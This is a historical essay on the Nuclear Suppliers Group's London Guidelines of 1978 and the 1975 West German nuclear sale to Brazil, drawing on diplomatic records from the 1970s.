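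The United States, whose own paper had contained the substance of the Canadian idea a year earlier, stayed out of the dispute. Elliott and Lodal thought it could probably isolate France and West Germany but could not change their minds, because neither depended enough on American nuclear exports. France wanted COCOM to be more liberal about reactor exports, at a time when it hoped to sell the Soviet Union six to twelve power reactors. It also wanted the Americans to loosen their hold over French firms working under American licences, and to relax a rule about uranium that the Soviet Union enriched for Western customers. But Washington had already promised to be sympathetic to all three requests to get France into the talks, so it had little left to offer. An open fight would also have broken Kissinger's assurance and might have ended the talks.

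Canada gave way on full-scope safeguards. Prime Minister Trudeau still seemed interested in them when he had lunch with Kissinger in Ottawa on 15 October, and he complained of "crass business interests" that called proliferation insoluble and wanted to keep selling. Kissinger said that an effort must be made, although his own government was not supporting Canada on the issue. The British then tried a compromise, but none of the others would accept it. In November the seven settled for France's agreement to consider full-scope safeguards in future. The Americans also had to reduce their demand for compulsory supplier involvement in sensitive plants to a recommendation.

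The French government approved the guidelines at the end of November. It asked for confirmation that they would apply equally to buyers inside and outside the treaty, so that nobody could call them discriminatory.

Elliott and Lodal, who foresaw the main terms of the guidelines in September, called the result "a significant accomplishment" because a year earlier Washington had not known whether France would apply any safeguards at all. That seems a fair judgement of the diplomacy, but the gap that India had exposed was still partly open. Vest told Kissinger in January 1976 that the guidelines had closed many loopholes but could not prevent a country from developing the technology by itself.

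### From seven members to fifteen

British and American officials had discussed adding members as early as June 1975. Britain wanted to include the Netherlands, its partner in the centrifuge enterprise Urenco. The Americans agreed but worried that newcomers would reopen every issue, and that the Dutch might insist on selling enrichment technology only to members of the treaty, a condition France would reject.

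In November 1975 the seven, of which only the Soviet Union was communist, decided to expand in two steps. They first invited Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and two communist states, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. In June 1976 they added Switzerland and Poland, which was also communist. Switzerland waited until it had ratified the treaty and formally joined in April 1977 as the fifteenth member.

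Every invitation raised the question of which other countries could then claim a place. The group did not invite Australia, whose case for joining rested on its uranium, because South Africa, Niger and Gabon could then have asked to join on the same grounds. The members discussed admitting "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision. The United States hesitated to bring in Brazil, partly because it did not want the Soviet Union to hear its conversations with Brazil about non-proliferation.

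### The second attempt and the decision to publish

Britain raised full-scope safeguards again at the meeting of 11–12 November 1976, just after Ford had lost the presidential election to Jimmy Carter. The British chairman reported in *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023) that the American delegates could neither propose nor agree to anything until the new administration took office.

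Carter gave non-proliferation a higher priority and reversed Kissinger's approach, so American diplomats now lobbied openly for full-scope safeguards. At the seventh meeting, in April 1977, Britain and the Soviet Union proposed a joint draft that would have added these safeguards to the guidelines. Most delegations supported it. A summary of the British record, *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912*, names only the French as opponents, but Burr counts the West Germans as well, and American officials described both governments as unwilling that September. The April meeting was the third in a row at which the group failed to agree on changes to the guidelines.

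By September, according to the State Department's *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1977), the group was close to breaking up. France was threatening to take no active part in future meetings. The Soviet delegates planned to "excoriate and isolate" the French and West Germans and were threatening to leave a group they considered hopeless. The Americans therefore aimed mainly to prevent anyone from leaving and to keep the safeguards question open. They achieved both at the meeting of 20–21 September. The members amended the guidelines to provide for further review of their common safeguards requirements. France refused any deadline because it did not want to face another meeting at which everyone criticised it, but it agreed that the suppliers would meet again in 1978 "as necessary".

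The Americans had also learned to use the consensus rule themselves. They made clear that new members would need unanimous approval, so that nobody could block stricter rules by bringing in governments that opposed them.

Participants at the same meeting decided to publish the guidelines. Companies needed to know the rules to follow them, and the Dutch and the Swedes were uneasy about the secrecy, which members of Congress had also criticised. Developing countries suspected a secret cartel, and American officials thought outsiders probably imagined the rules were stricter than they were. Even so, the State Department would have preferred to wait until the text included full-scope safeguards. Joseph Nye, who was responsible for non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, warned the British that if the group published its guidelines and took in more members, France could argue that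 the group's work was finished.

West Germany, with some Japanese and Canadian support, made a late and unsuccessful attempt to change the clause that limited the guidelines to sales to non-nuclear-weapon states. It feared how its public and parliament would react to a text that widened the treaty's distinction between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. Each government then drafted its own covering note to the IAEA, and the British chairman, Patrick Moberly, checked the drafts for discrepancies that might make the consensus appear to be breaking down. No government could publish until all were ready.

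The IAEA released the guidelines in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254. (They were still confidential in January 1976, when Sarkar says the group published them.) In May 1978, French officials told the British that they would not block another meeting if the others wanted one, but that it would revive the old suspicion that the suppliers were ganging up. The full group did not meet again until March 1991.

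## What did the London Guidelines require?

The IAEA released the London Guidelines in February 1978 and issued no revised version until July 1992. For those fourteen years, exporters worked from the same sixteen paragraphs, with annexes that listed the controlled goods and set standards for guarding nuclear material.

### Fifteen letters instead of a treaty

On 11 January 1978, fifteen governments each wrote to the IAEA's director general to report their own decision to follow the guidelines, which none of them signed. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978) prints their letters ahead of the text. In the standard letter, a government "has decided" to act in accordance with the attached principles when it considers nuclear exports. One stated reason is the need to remove safeguards "from the field of commercial competition".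 The government makes no promise to the other fourteen and could change its policy without breaking a treaty.

American officials had described the arrangement in the same way when the seven founders settled the text. *Memorandum From David Elliott and John Marcum of the National Security Council* told Brent Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser, that it would consist of "common policies adopted on the political level by each of the participants" rather than an international agreement.

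Each government sent its own letter, so it could state its own position. Canada wrote that it would also apply other principles it considered pertinent, which let it ask buyers for more. Italy wrote that nothing in the guidelines could limit its rights under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland admitted that they could not yet fully apply the rules on technology because they lacked the necessary laws. Czechoslovakia and Poland went further than the text and said they would sell listed goods only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The Soviet Union, which had pressed for that rule in London, promised only to keep seeking agreement on it.

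Governments outside the group could also adopt the guidelines by writing a letter. Australia, which the group had decided not to invite, did so within weeks, and Finland followed in 1980, according to the IAEA's running record, *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978).

### Conditions of sale

Nearly all of the sixteen paragraphs set out what suppliers "should" do, and none uses "shall", the usual verb of a treaty. They differ in how much discretion they leave the supplier. Some set conditions for a sale that the buyer must accept, so a supplier that follows the guidelines has to refuse if the buyer won't agree. Others call only for encouragement, effort or restraint, and a supplier can comply with those and still sell.

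The conditions apply to exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it has joined the treaty. Exports to nuclear-weapon states are exempt. Stewart found that one of Britain's aims in 1975 was to keep the guidelines from affecting its own status as a nuclear-weapon state, and he thinks the other nuclear powers probably had the same aim.

Paragraph 2 requires the buyer's government to give a formal assurance excluding any use that would result in "any nuclear explosive device". Like the Zangger wording, this rules out a "peaceful" explosion such as India's.

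Paragraph 3 covers physical protection, meaning guards, fences and secure transport. The buyer's government is responsible for it, but supplier and buyer should agree on the level. The strictest level begins at 2 kilograms of separated plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. It calls for vetted staff, guards in close contact with armed or other response forces, and escorts for every shipment. These measures are meant to stop thieves and saboteurs, and they do nothing to stop a government that wants to use the material itself.

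Paragraph 4 allows the export of listed items only under IAEA safeguards. Suppliers should make exceptions only after consulting one another. The paragraph also cites an IAEA board document, GOV/1621, which ties the length of a safeguards agreement to the use of the supplied items, so that inspections do not stop on a fixed date while the buyer still has the plutonium. The IAEA's 1968 rules had called continued safeguards on such material merely "desirable".

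Under paragraph 8, the buyer should agree not to design or operate an imported enrichment plant, or any plant based on its technology, to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. The American draft of June 1975 had set the limit at weapons grade. The lower limit matters because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 20 per cent.

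Paragraph 10 covers re-exports. If the buyer passes on listed goods, or exports goods it made with the supplier's help, the next buyer must give the same assurances. For heavy water, weapons-usable material and sensitive plants and technology, the original supplier must also consent.

### Copies of an imported plant

The Zangger Committee's rules did not cover a second plant that a buyer built using what it had learned from an imported one. Once suppliers began to sell technology and training along with equipment, a single sale could lead to several uninspected plants.

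Requiring safeguards on copied plants would not have been enough, because someone would have to show that a plant was a copy. The buyer could always claim that its engineers had designed it themselves from published research.

Paragraph 6 therefore relies on a presumption. A buyer of a plant for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production, or of its major components or technology, must accept safeguards on every plant "of the same type" that it builds during an agreed period. An annex sets this period at a minimum of 20 years, normally starting when the imported plant starts up. If the supplier has sold only technology, the period starts when a plant of that type built afterwards starts up. The "conclusive presumption" is that these plants use the supplier's technology, so the buyer cannot escape safeguards by proving otherwise. If an imported plant started up in 1980, the rule would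 cover any plant of the same type that started up before 2000.

Plants already under safeguards remain under them after the period ends. A safeguards agreement must also remain in effect at all times, so that the buyer, or the supplier after consulting the buyer, can still identify a later plant as a copy. But the presumption no longer applies, and the buyer can dispute that the plant is a copy.

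A plant's process determines its type. Two centrifuge plants are of the same type, and so are two reprocessing plants that use solvent extraction, the standard method of separating plutonium with an organic liquid. If a country imported one kind of enrichment plant and then built another kind, the presumption would not apply.

"Technology" is also defined narrowly, as unpublished technical data "in physical form" that the supplying country has designated as important. This includes drawings and manuals if the supplier designates them, but not what a trainee remembers. The U.S. State Department's *Discussion Paper Prepared by the Verification Panel Working Group*, from mid-1975, had used the broader phrase "unpublished technology".

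France had accepted a version of the rule before the guidelines appeared. The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 18 March 1976* (1976) covers a reprocessing plant that France had agreed to build in Pakistan. Under it, any solvent-extraction plant that Pakistan built within a period to be agreed would count as based on French information. The agreement was broader than the later guidelines in one respect, since it covered information "in all forms in which such information can be transferred". It would also come back into force if Pakistan used French information to build another plant after the agreement ended. Under an agreement with South Africa, published as *France-International Atomic Energy Agency-South Africa* (1977), transferring technological information also triggered safeguards.

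Paragraph 6 did not apply to reactors, however. A buyer could still copy an imported reactor, as India had, without opening the copy to inspectors, as long as it used its own fuel and heavy water.

### Restraint, encouragement and consultation

The wording is much weaker for the most dangerous exports. Under paragraph 7, suppliers should "exercise restraint" in transferring sensitive plants, technology and weapons-usable materials, but the paragraph does not define restraint or forbid any sale. A supplier that decides to export an enrichment or reprocessing plant should "encourage" the buyer to accept the supplier's involvement or multinational participation instead of a purely national plant, but the sale can go ahead even if the buyer refuses.

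This ruled out little. In March 1976 Sauvagnargues, the French foreign minister, told Kissinger that selling the plant to Pakistan was in keeping with the London principles and that he saw no reason not to sign, according to the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). His reading of the text is hard to fault.

Paragraph 9 covers plutonium and other weapons-usable material after a sale. Suppliers should "endeavour" to get a say in where and how the buyer reprocesses, stores and uses the material, but only "whenever appropriate and practicable". Under other paragraphs, suppliers should support the IAEA, encourage designers to make sensitive equipment easier to inspect, and be prudent about technology that paragraph 6 does not cover.

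Under paragraph 14, suppliers should consult other governments about sensitive cases "as each deems appropriate", so a supplier can decide that it has nothing to discuss. The wording is firmer if a supplier suspects that a buyer has broken its promises, particularly by exploding a nuclear device or ending safeguards illegally. Suppliers should then consult promptly, and until they finish they "will not act" in a way that could undermine measures the others may take. This provision addresses undercutting most directly, because a supplier that follows it will not take over a contract that a rival is about to suspend. After consulting, the suppliers should agree on a response, which "could include" ending nuclear exports to the buyer, but the text has no procedure to follow if they disagree.

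Paragraph 5 kept the question of full-scope safeguards open by committing suppliers to reconsider their requirements, but only "whenever appropriate". Paragraph 16 requires unanimous consent for any change.

### The trigger list in 1978

The London group adopted the Zangger Committee's categories almost word for word, from nuclear material and reactors to enrichment equipment. It added heavy water production plants and equipment specially designed for them.

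Small quantities of some goods do not trigger safeguards:

| Item | Amount below which the conditions do not apply |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 500 kg a year to one country |
| Depleted uranium, or thorium | 1,000 kg a year to one country |
| Plutonium or enriched uranium | 50 "effective grams" a year to one country |
| Heavy water | 200 kg of deuterium a year to one country, or about a tonne of heavy water |
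| Nuclear-grade graphite | 30 tonnes a year to one country |
| Zirconium tubes for reactors | 500 kg a year |

Effective grams count less dangerous material as a smaller amount. For plutonium, they equal its weight in grams. For enriched uranium, the agency multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, so 50 effective grams corresponds to 1.25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent (1,250 × 0.2² = 50). Reprocessing, enrichment and heavy-water plants have no lower limit, so even a pilot plant counts.

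The 1974 list referred to enrichment equipment only in general terms. The 1978 version gave examples, including centrifuge assemblies, the porous barriers used in gaseous diffusion, and large compressors that can withstand corrosive uranium gas. But it still covered equipment other than complete plants only if that equipment was specially designed or prepared for nuclear work. The West German economics ministry could therefore still have called the Borsig compressors conventional machines, even though the list now included heavy-water plants. Dual-use items as a class were not added until 1992.

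### A reactor and a pilot reprocessing plant

Suppose a country outside the treaty has built a reactor by itself and runs it on its own uranium. It now orders another reactor and a pilot reprocessing plant that uses solvent extraction, both from abroad.

Under the London Guidelines, the seller of a reactor and a reprocessing plant must get an assurance from the buyer's government that neither will contribute to a nuclear explosive. The seller and buyer must also agree on physical protection. The buyer must accept IAEA safeguards on the reactor, its fuel, the reprocessing plant and the plutonium that comes out of either facility. Because the reprocessing plant is sensitive, the buyer must also accept safeguards on any other solvent-extraction plant it starts up in at least the next 20 years. The buyer cannot re-export the plant, its technology or any separated plutonium without the seller's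 consent.

The seller should also suggest a multinational plant and try for a say over where the plutonium is stored and how it is used. If the buyer refuses these requests, the seller can still deliver both imports and say that it has followed the guidelines. It may consult other suppliers about whether the sale would add to the risk of conflict. It does not have to ask for inspection of the home-built reactor.

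That reactor therefore stays uninspected, along with its fuel supply and spent fuel. If the government sends the spent fuel to the imported reprocessing plant or a copy of it, the plutonium comes under safeguards there. To get plutonium that no inspector has counted, the government needs another way to extract it. It could use a plant it had before the sale, build one that relies on a different process, or secretly build a solvent-extraction plant with people who trained at the pilot plant.

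Inspection can also be temporary. Under the French agreement with Pakistan, a plant or reactor that is not itself under safeguards is listed for inspection only "while" it contains safeguarded material. If the government in the example put safeguarded plutonium into its home-built reactor, inspectors could visit the reactor while the plutonium was there, but they would have no continuing right to inspect it after the plutonium was removed.

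The buyer can keep every promise and still build up a stock of separated plutonium under inspection. If it later decides to break those promises, it will already have the material for a bomb.

Under the Zangger rules, the same seller would have asked for safeguards on both imports and their plutonium, but it would have had no duty to ask about a copied plant. The rules differ in several other ways:

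| | Zangger rules, 1974 | London Guidelines, 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty | All non-nuclear-weapon states |
| Copied sensitive plants | Not covered | Under safeguards |
| Heavy-water plants | Not listed until December 1978 | Listed |
| Physical protection | No requirement | Level agreed with the buyer |
| Enrichment above 20 per cent | No limit | Supplier's consent |
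| Re-export | Safeguards if the next buyer is outside the treaty | Same assurances from every buyer, and supplier's consent for sensitive items |

Buyers that belonged to the treaty had already renounced nuclear weapons and accepted full-scope safeguards. For them, the main new restrictions were the limit on enrichment and the need for the supplier's consent to some re-exports. Some of these countries objected, partly because they had already made those commitments.

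### Vest's assessment

According to the summary of Vest's January 1976 memorandum, *George Vest to the Secretary, 'Nuclear Suppliers Status Report'* (1976), the guidelines had closed loopholes in earlier agreements and put France and West Germany on record as willing to restrict access to sensitive technology. But they would not affect "indigenous" development, nor would they prevent "unsafeguarded developments" or the acquisition of sensitive technology.

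These weaknesses had different causes. No export rule can stop a country from developing a technology by itself. But the suppliers could have refused to sell sensitive technology or made full-scope safeguards a condition of sale, and they had failed to agree on either.

Elliott and Marcum expected the guidelines to broaden the use of safeguards considerably. They also saw clear evidence that the talks had made France and West Germany more sensitive to the danger of proliferation. Scowcroft wrote on their memorandum that it looked like "clear progress". But Elliott and Marcum had also repeated the staff's earlier warning that the agreement would not prevent sales such as West Germany's to Brazil.

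## Why did West Germany sell Brazil a complete fuel cycle?

By the time Elliott and Marcum repeated this warning, West Germany and Brazil had made their deal. Their foreign ministers signed it in Bonn on 27 June 1975, two months after the suppliers first met in London. Brazil could order up to eight large power reactors over 15 years. West German companies would also train Brazilian engineers and scientists, look for uranium in Brazil, and build plants there to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. The package was worth about DM 12 billion in the long run, according to *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021), and was the largest single export in German history. *Roots of animosity* (Hilfrich, 2014) notes that no supplier had sold a complete fuel cycle to a developing country before.

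West Germany included enrichment and reprocessing plants in the sale because they won it the order. Most of the money was in the reactors, and the CIA memorandum *The FRG-Brazil Nuclear Sale* (1977) judged that West Germany would lose very little commercially if it left the other plants out. Its competitors had refused to supply such plants. France would not sell Brazil its gaseous diffusion technology. Early in 1975 the American company Bechtel proposed power stations and an enrichment plant, but the State Department made clear that it would not let the technology leave the country (Patti and Spektor, *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency*, 2020).

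### Brazil's doubts about American fuel

Brazil imported almost all its oil, and its military government relied on rapid growth for its popularity. After the oil shock of 1973, officials planned to build eight nuclear power stations by 1990 and wanted to make the fuel in Brazil.

Brazil's first power reactor, Angra 1, came from the American company Westinghouse and depended on enriched uranium from the US Atomic Energy Commission. When the commission stopped signing new contracts in the summer of 1974, it also reclassified its existing commitments to supply 45 foreign reactors, two of them Brazilian, as "conditional", according to *Atoms for Brazil, dangers for all* (Gall, 1976). Brazil's contracts, signed two months earlier, allowed for this, but the Brazilian government was outraged, and nationalists called the decision a plot to hold the country back.

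A Westinghouse spokesman said that his company had "pretty well" secured Brazil's further reactor orders until the fuel contracts fell through. Gall doubts this, and the dates support him. Brazilian and West German officials began negotiating in February 1974, before either the fuel decision or India's test. The loss of American fuel made a West German deal more urgent and easier to defend at home, but Brazil had wanted its own enrichment plant for two decades. In the 1950s it had ordered centrifuges from German scientists, but the American occupation authorities seized them.

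Status also mattered to Brazil. An internal memorandum of August 1975 predicted that peaceful "nuclearization" would transform the country's international standing. Brazil had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its leaders thought would permanently limit the technology available to them, and since 1967 the military government had deliberately kept open the option of a "peaceful" nuclear explosion. Gall also stresses rivalry with Argentina, which was ahead in nuclear technology, but Patti and Spektor, who had access to Brazilian records, found little sign that Brazil's leaders feared an arms race with their neighbour.

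Brazilian scientists were less enthusiastic. Many asked why a country with so many undammed rivers needed such a large nuclear programme. Others preferred reactors that ran on natural uranium.

### Jobs, votes and reactor orders in Bonn

Helmut Schmidt became West German chancellor in May 1974, after Willy Brandt resigned over an East German spy in his office. His Social Democrats governed with the smaller Free Democrats, who had close ties to business. The economy was in trouble, the trade unions were restless and the opposition was rising in the polls. Bandarra argues that these domestic pressures, more than any foreign policy plan, explain why Schmidt wanted the sale so much.

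The reactor builder Kraftwerk Union needed six or seven orders a year to make a profit. Brazil's eight reactors equalled half of all the foreign orders the West German nuclear industry had received since 1968. The CIA estimated that cancellation could cost 20,000 jobs in the nuclear industry. Supporters of the deal cited larger figures, including more than 100,000 new hires over 15 years. Schmidt showed the American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, figures for the jobs at risk and told him the issue was "extraordinarily important" to him.

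West Germany also took on the financial risk. Five banks lent $1 billion for the first two reactors at favourable rates, and half of that debt came from a state development bank at 7.25 per cent interest. In return, West Germany hoped for Brazilian uranium, though nobody knew how much there was. In mid-1975 Brazilian officials reported a find of 50,000 tons, but two months later they reduced the estimate to 1,500 tons.

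Some West German diplomats opposed the deal. Hellmuth Roth, the foreign ministry's disarmament specialist, wrote in February 1975 that the planned safeguards were inadequate. He wrote again before the signing, calling the idea that the sale served non-proliferation a "self-delusion". The foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, suggested consultations on Roth's paper, but they never took place. The cabinet listened instead to Peter Hermes, who ran the ministry's trade division and led the negotiations with Brazil.

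### The jet nozzle

Brazil wanted gas centrifuges, which West Germany could not export without the consent of Britain and the Netherlands, its partners in Urenco. Bandarra says that both partners vetoed the sale. Patti and Spektor put more weight on Bonn's own doubts and on American pressure. In their account, West German officials decided against exporting centrifuges as early as May 1974 but did not tell the Brazilians at once, probably because they feared losing the contract.

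Both explanations can be true. Hermes thought it would be dangerous to sell machines that could make weapons-grade uranium, and a partner's veto would have stopped the sale whatever he thought. But Bonn cannot have given up entirely in May 1974, because Hilfrich found that Britain protested in April 1975 when West Germany asked to export enrichment technology to Brazil through Urenco.

West Germany offered the jet nozzle process instead. The physicist Erwin Becker had developed it at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, where it had reached only the pilot stage. Compressors drive uranium hexafluoride gas, mixed with a much lighter gas, through a narrow slit and around a tightly curved wall. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, press outwards more strongly. A blade at the end of the curve splits the stream, and the gas farther from the wall, which contains slightly more uranium-235,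 goes on to the next stage.

Each stage enriches the uranium only slightly. If a stage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.5 per cent, turning natural uranium (0.71 per cent uranium-235) into reactor fuel at 3.2 per cent takes at least 103 stages. The ratio must grow about 4.6 times, and 1.015¹⁰³ is about 4.6. For uranium at 90 per cent, the ratio must grow more than 1,250 times, which takes at least 480 stages. The gas must be compressed repeatedly, so the process uses enormous amounts of electricity.

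Hermes argued that this inefficiency would make it hard for Brazil to use the process for weapons. According to Bandarra, the enrichment planned under the 1975 agreement was 1.9 to 3.2 per cent, far below weapons grade. The argument was reasonable about cost and time, but a government willing to pay for more stages could keep enriching. South African scientists, who had obtained the technology from West Germany under a 1974 licence, later adapted it to make weapons-grade uranium.

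Once centrifuges were ruled out, the jet nozzle process gave West Germany another reason to want the deal. West Germany needed a large plant to show that the process was commercially viable. According to Bandarra, it could not build one at home because the Paris agreements of 1954 barred it from enriching uranium there. Brazil's new state nuclear company, Nuclebrás, would now help pay for the development.

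It is less clear why Brazil agreed to pay for an unproven process. The Wilson Center's *Brazil's 1975 Nuclear Agreement with West Germany* summarises interviews with Brazilian officials, which suggest that Brazil either did not know about the technical problems or had no other way to close the deal. Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, because the physicist José Goldemberg and other scientists had warned the government about the risks.

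### Safeguards that followed the know-how

The 1975 agreement depended on a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which the agency's board approved on 26 February 1976. This was the first agreement to put uranium enrichment under safeguards in a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The new agreement went beyond ordinary project safeguards because it also covered know-how, so any plant Brazil built with what it had learned from the West Germans would come under inspection. The safeguards would last for the working life of the installations, even if the agreement between the two countries ended first. Brazil also accepted conditions on re-exports and promised not to use any of the supplies or technical information for a nuclear explosive.

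Brazil would not accept inspection of facilities it developed without West German help, and the agreement did not cover them. Schmidt told the National Press Club in Washington that Brazil had taken on "even greater duties" than a member of the treaty. The agreement's rules on technology and re-exports went further than the treaty's text, but treaty members also had to accept full-scope safeguards, and Brazil did not.

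Gall observed at the time that nobody seemed to know how inspectors would apply safeguards to technical knowledge. A semi-official commentary, printed in the Brazilian press beside the text of the 1975 agreement, suggested that Brazil had not given up nuclear devices for good. According to the commentary, Brazilian technicians might become familiar with the jet nozzle and then develop their own technology.

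### Was the sale legal, and was it safe?

West German officials defended the deal mainly on legal grounds. They argued that West Germany had obtained more safeguards than the treaty required for exports, and that Article IV encouraged trade in nuclear technology. Genscher told President Carter that West Germany had to honour a signed contract and that its reputation as a supplier depended on doing so. Officials also argued that developing countries would see a ban as discrimination, and that a deal with inspections brought Brazil closer to the treaty's rules than a refusal would.

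The main point of the legal argument was sound, although Article IV gives rights to members of the treaty and Brazil was not one. For the American side, Joseph Nye told Hermes in February 1977 that the treaty was no longer enough to prevent proliferation, since India had drawn on a civilian programme for its nuclear explosion. A reprocessing plant would give Brazil separated plutonium, and nobody could be sure what a future military government would do with it. The United States then had more than 50 power reactors and no commercial reprocessing plant operating, so American officials saw no economic reason for Brazil to have one. Carter agreed ("Clear to me also") when his national security adviser wrote that Brazil wished to keep the option of nuclear arms open.

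Hermes answered the Indian example by saying that other countries had supplied India. This was true, but in saying so he conceded that civilian supplies could help a country make a bomb. Schmidt hardly discussed the military side. In late 1977 he described the possible spread of nuclear weapons in South America as "a matter for the Americans". In the terms of the earlier sales example, he judged the harm to West Germany too small to justify losing the order.

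### Ford's quiet objections

American officials objected before the signing, but quietly and without the support of their superiors. In March 1975 Fred Iklé asked the West German embassy to delay the deal until the suppliers had agreed on common rules. Hermes suspected that American companies would take the contract if West Germany waited. A few weeks later the deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, repeated the request for a delay.

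Kissinger did not press the matter. He wanted Brazil as an ally in South America, and he feared that if West Germany withdrew, France would take its place. Members of Congress were furious, and Senator John Pastore said the deal made a "mockery of the Monroe Doctrine", the old American policy of keeping European powers out of the hemisphere. Kissinger was angrier with his own staff, whom he blamed for leaks to the press. "We are not a nonproliferation agency," he told them two weeks before the signing. When the West German president and Genscher visited Washington a few days later, Ford did not mention the subject.

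Kissinger then helped the safeguards agreement through the IAEA. Brent Scowcroft wanted to postpone the vote and seek tighter terms from Brazil, but Kissinger flew to Brasília in February 1976 and promised American support "without reservations". American diplomats explained that voting for the safeguards did not mean endorsing the sale. Officials in Bonn could easily miss the distinction. Schmidt had already claimed publicly that Washington had never protested, and his own ambassador had to correct him.

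After Ford lost the election of November 1976, his officials made a more serious attempt, offering Brazil economic aid and a guaranteed supply of fuel if it gave up the enrichment and reprocessing plants. The Brazilians replied that they could not cancel outright but might accept a moratorium. At the end of December Seymour Rubin, a lawyer close to Carter, went to Brasília in secret on behalf of both the outgoing and incoming administrations, and President Ernesto Geisel's chief of staff received him warmly. According to Patti and Spektor, Charles Robinson, a State Department official, then discussed the plan with Geisel himself. Their source is an interview with Robinson, and they found no document that confirms the meeting.

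### Carter's dispute with Schmidt

Carter had promised during his campaign to stop the sale. The vice-president-elect, Walter Mondale, asked Schmidt in November 1976 to do nothing before the inauguration, and Schmidt agreed to hold back the plans for a pilot reprocessing plant. Schmidt was willing to admit in private that politics might force him to give way.

The new administration made this much harder for him within weeks of taking office. In late January Nye told reporters, off the record, that Washington was trying to persuade West Germany to stop the transfers in exchange for American fuel deliveries to Brazil. Mondale visited Bonn, and newspapers reported that Carter was "unalterably opposed" to the treaty, although Schmidt had asked for confidentiality. The State Department then announced that Brazil had agreed to renegotiate, which it had not officially done. Brazil broke off the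 secret talks in mid-February.

In Washington that month, Hermes refused to discuss any change to the contract. He also rejected the offer of American fuel for Brazil, partly because it would compete with fuel from Urenco. Warren Christopher, the American deputy secretary of state, warned of "highly unwelcome consequences" if Bonn sent the plans without further consultation.

At the end of March, Washington asked its allies to respond within 72 hours to Carter's upcoming statement on nuclear policy. Schmidt took this as an ultimatum. He told Vance on 31 March that he would "lose face in front of parliament and our industry" if he did not carry out the treaty, and he had the plans sent before Carter could speak on 7 April.

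The CIA thought Schmidt was making a calculated gamble that Carter would not punish his strongest ally. The West German opposition had urged Schmidt to resist, so it could hardly attack him for it. Carter soon proposed that both sides stop arguing in public, and by the time the two men met in London in May, the immediate crisis had passed. In June West Germany promised to export no more reprocessing plants, but exempted the contract with Brazil.

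Hilfrich blames Carter's public demands for turning the contract into a question of national pride. That is convincing for the spring of 1977, but quiet objections had also failed to prevent the signing in 1975. The secret talks with Brazil might have produced a moratorium, but the new administration's publicity ended them too early to know. In April 1977 the CIA judged that Brazil's leaders would almost certainly not give in to incentives or minor sanctions, and that major sanctions might split the army and bring years of instability. The CIA made this assessment after the quarrel, when Geisel could no longer compromise without appearing to obey Washington.

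### Soviet and Dutch objections

In July 1975 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kissinger that Brazil was on the path to nuclear weapons and wanted to use West German help. In March 1977 the Soviet ambassador in Bonn, Valentin Falin, urged Hermes to drop the enrichment and reprocessing plants and to take the American objections seriously.

*Der Spiegel* reported this visit in an article preserved in the Brazilian Embassy in Bonn's *Brazilian Ambassador to Bonn Reports on Soviet Pressure on West Germany* (1977). The article claimed that both superpowers had accepted the contract at first, and that Moscow had changed its position to please Carter and improve the prospects for an arms-control treaty. But Gromyko's complaint in 1975 shows that the Soviet Union objected before Carter was elected. Carter's election may still explain why Moscow now raised the objection directly with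 Bonn.

The Netherlands had more leverage, because Brazil's new reactors would need fuel until the jet nozzle worked, and Urenco was to supply it. The three Urenco governments approved the supply in October 1976, but the Dutch government withdrew its consent two months later. It argued that even with safeguards, Brazil could use a reprocessing plant to make a crude explosive, and at first it wanted Brazil to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also feared American retaliation against Urenco's planned enrichment plant at Almelo.

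The argument then turned to where Brazil would keep its plutonium. The IAEA's statute provided for international storage, but no such system existed, and Brazil insisted that any store on its soil be subject to Brazilian law. In 1978 the governments agreed that the plutonium would stay in Brazil under West German supervision, with access for Dutch and British officials on request. Brazil would export it only with West Germany's consent. The Dutch obtained tighter control over the plutonium but did not stop the reprocessing plant. Schmidt concluded from the dispute that West Germany needed its own enrichment plant.

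### One reactor and a secret programme

Brazil soon had less reason to celebrate its victory over Carter. When Geisel met his nuclear advisers in February 1978, they discussed construction delays, rising costs and their disappointment with the jet nozzle. They considered asking West Germany again for centrifuges. Geisel and his foreign minister even admitted that Brazil might join the Non-Proliferation Treaty if it had to do so to get them.

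Brazil's financial difficulties and the West German government's waning enthusiasm had nearly halted the cooperation by the end of the 1970s. Of the eight planned reactors, only Angra 2 has produced electricity, starting in 2000, and Angra 3 remains unfinished. The jet nozzle never became a commercial process, and the controversial reprocessing plant never went into operation.

In 1978 Brazil began a separate, secret programme without safeguards. Its aims included enriching uranium, building a nuclear-powered submarine and developing nuclear explosives. Officials bought materials and know-how abroad and worked with other countries, above all Argentina. The air force worked on laser enrichment. The navy developed centrifuges, and in 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil had learned to enrich uranium.

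The Wilson Center's *US Diplomatic Efforts Stalled Brazil's Nuclear Program in 1970s* attributes the secret programme largely to outside pressure. Brazil had not obtained centrifuges, and the safeguards limited what its scientists could do with West German technology, so it looked for a way to work without inspectors. The timing fits this explanation, since Geisel's energy minister had suggested speeding up national work on enrichment and reprocessing, if possible with the help of West German expatriates, as early as November 1976, when the government expected trouble from Carter. But Brazil had been interested in centrifuges long before the dispute, and it had kept this option open by insisting that home-built plants go uninspected.

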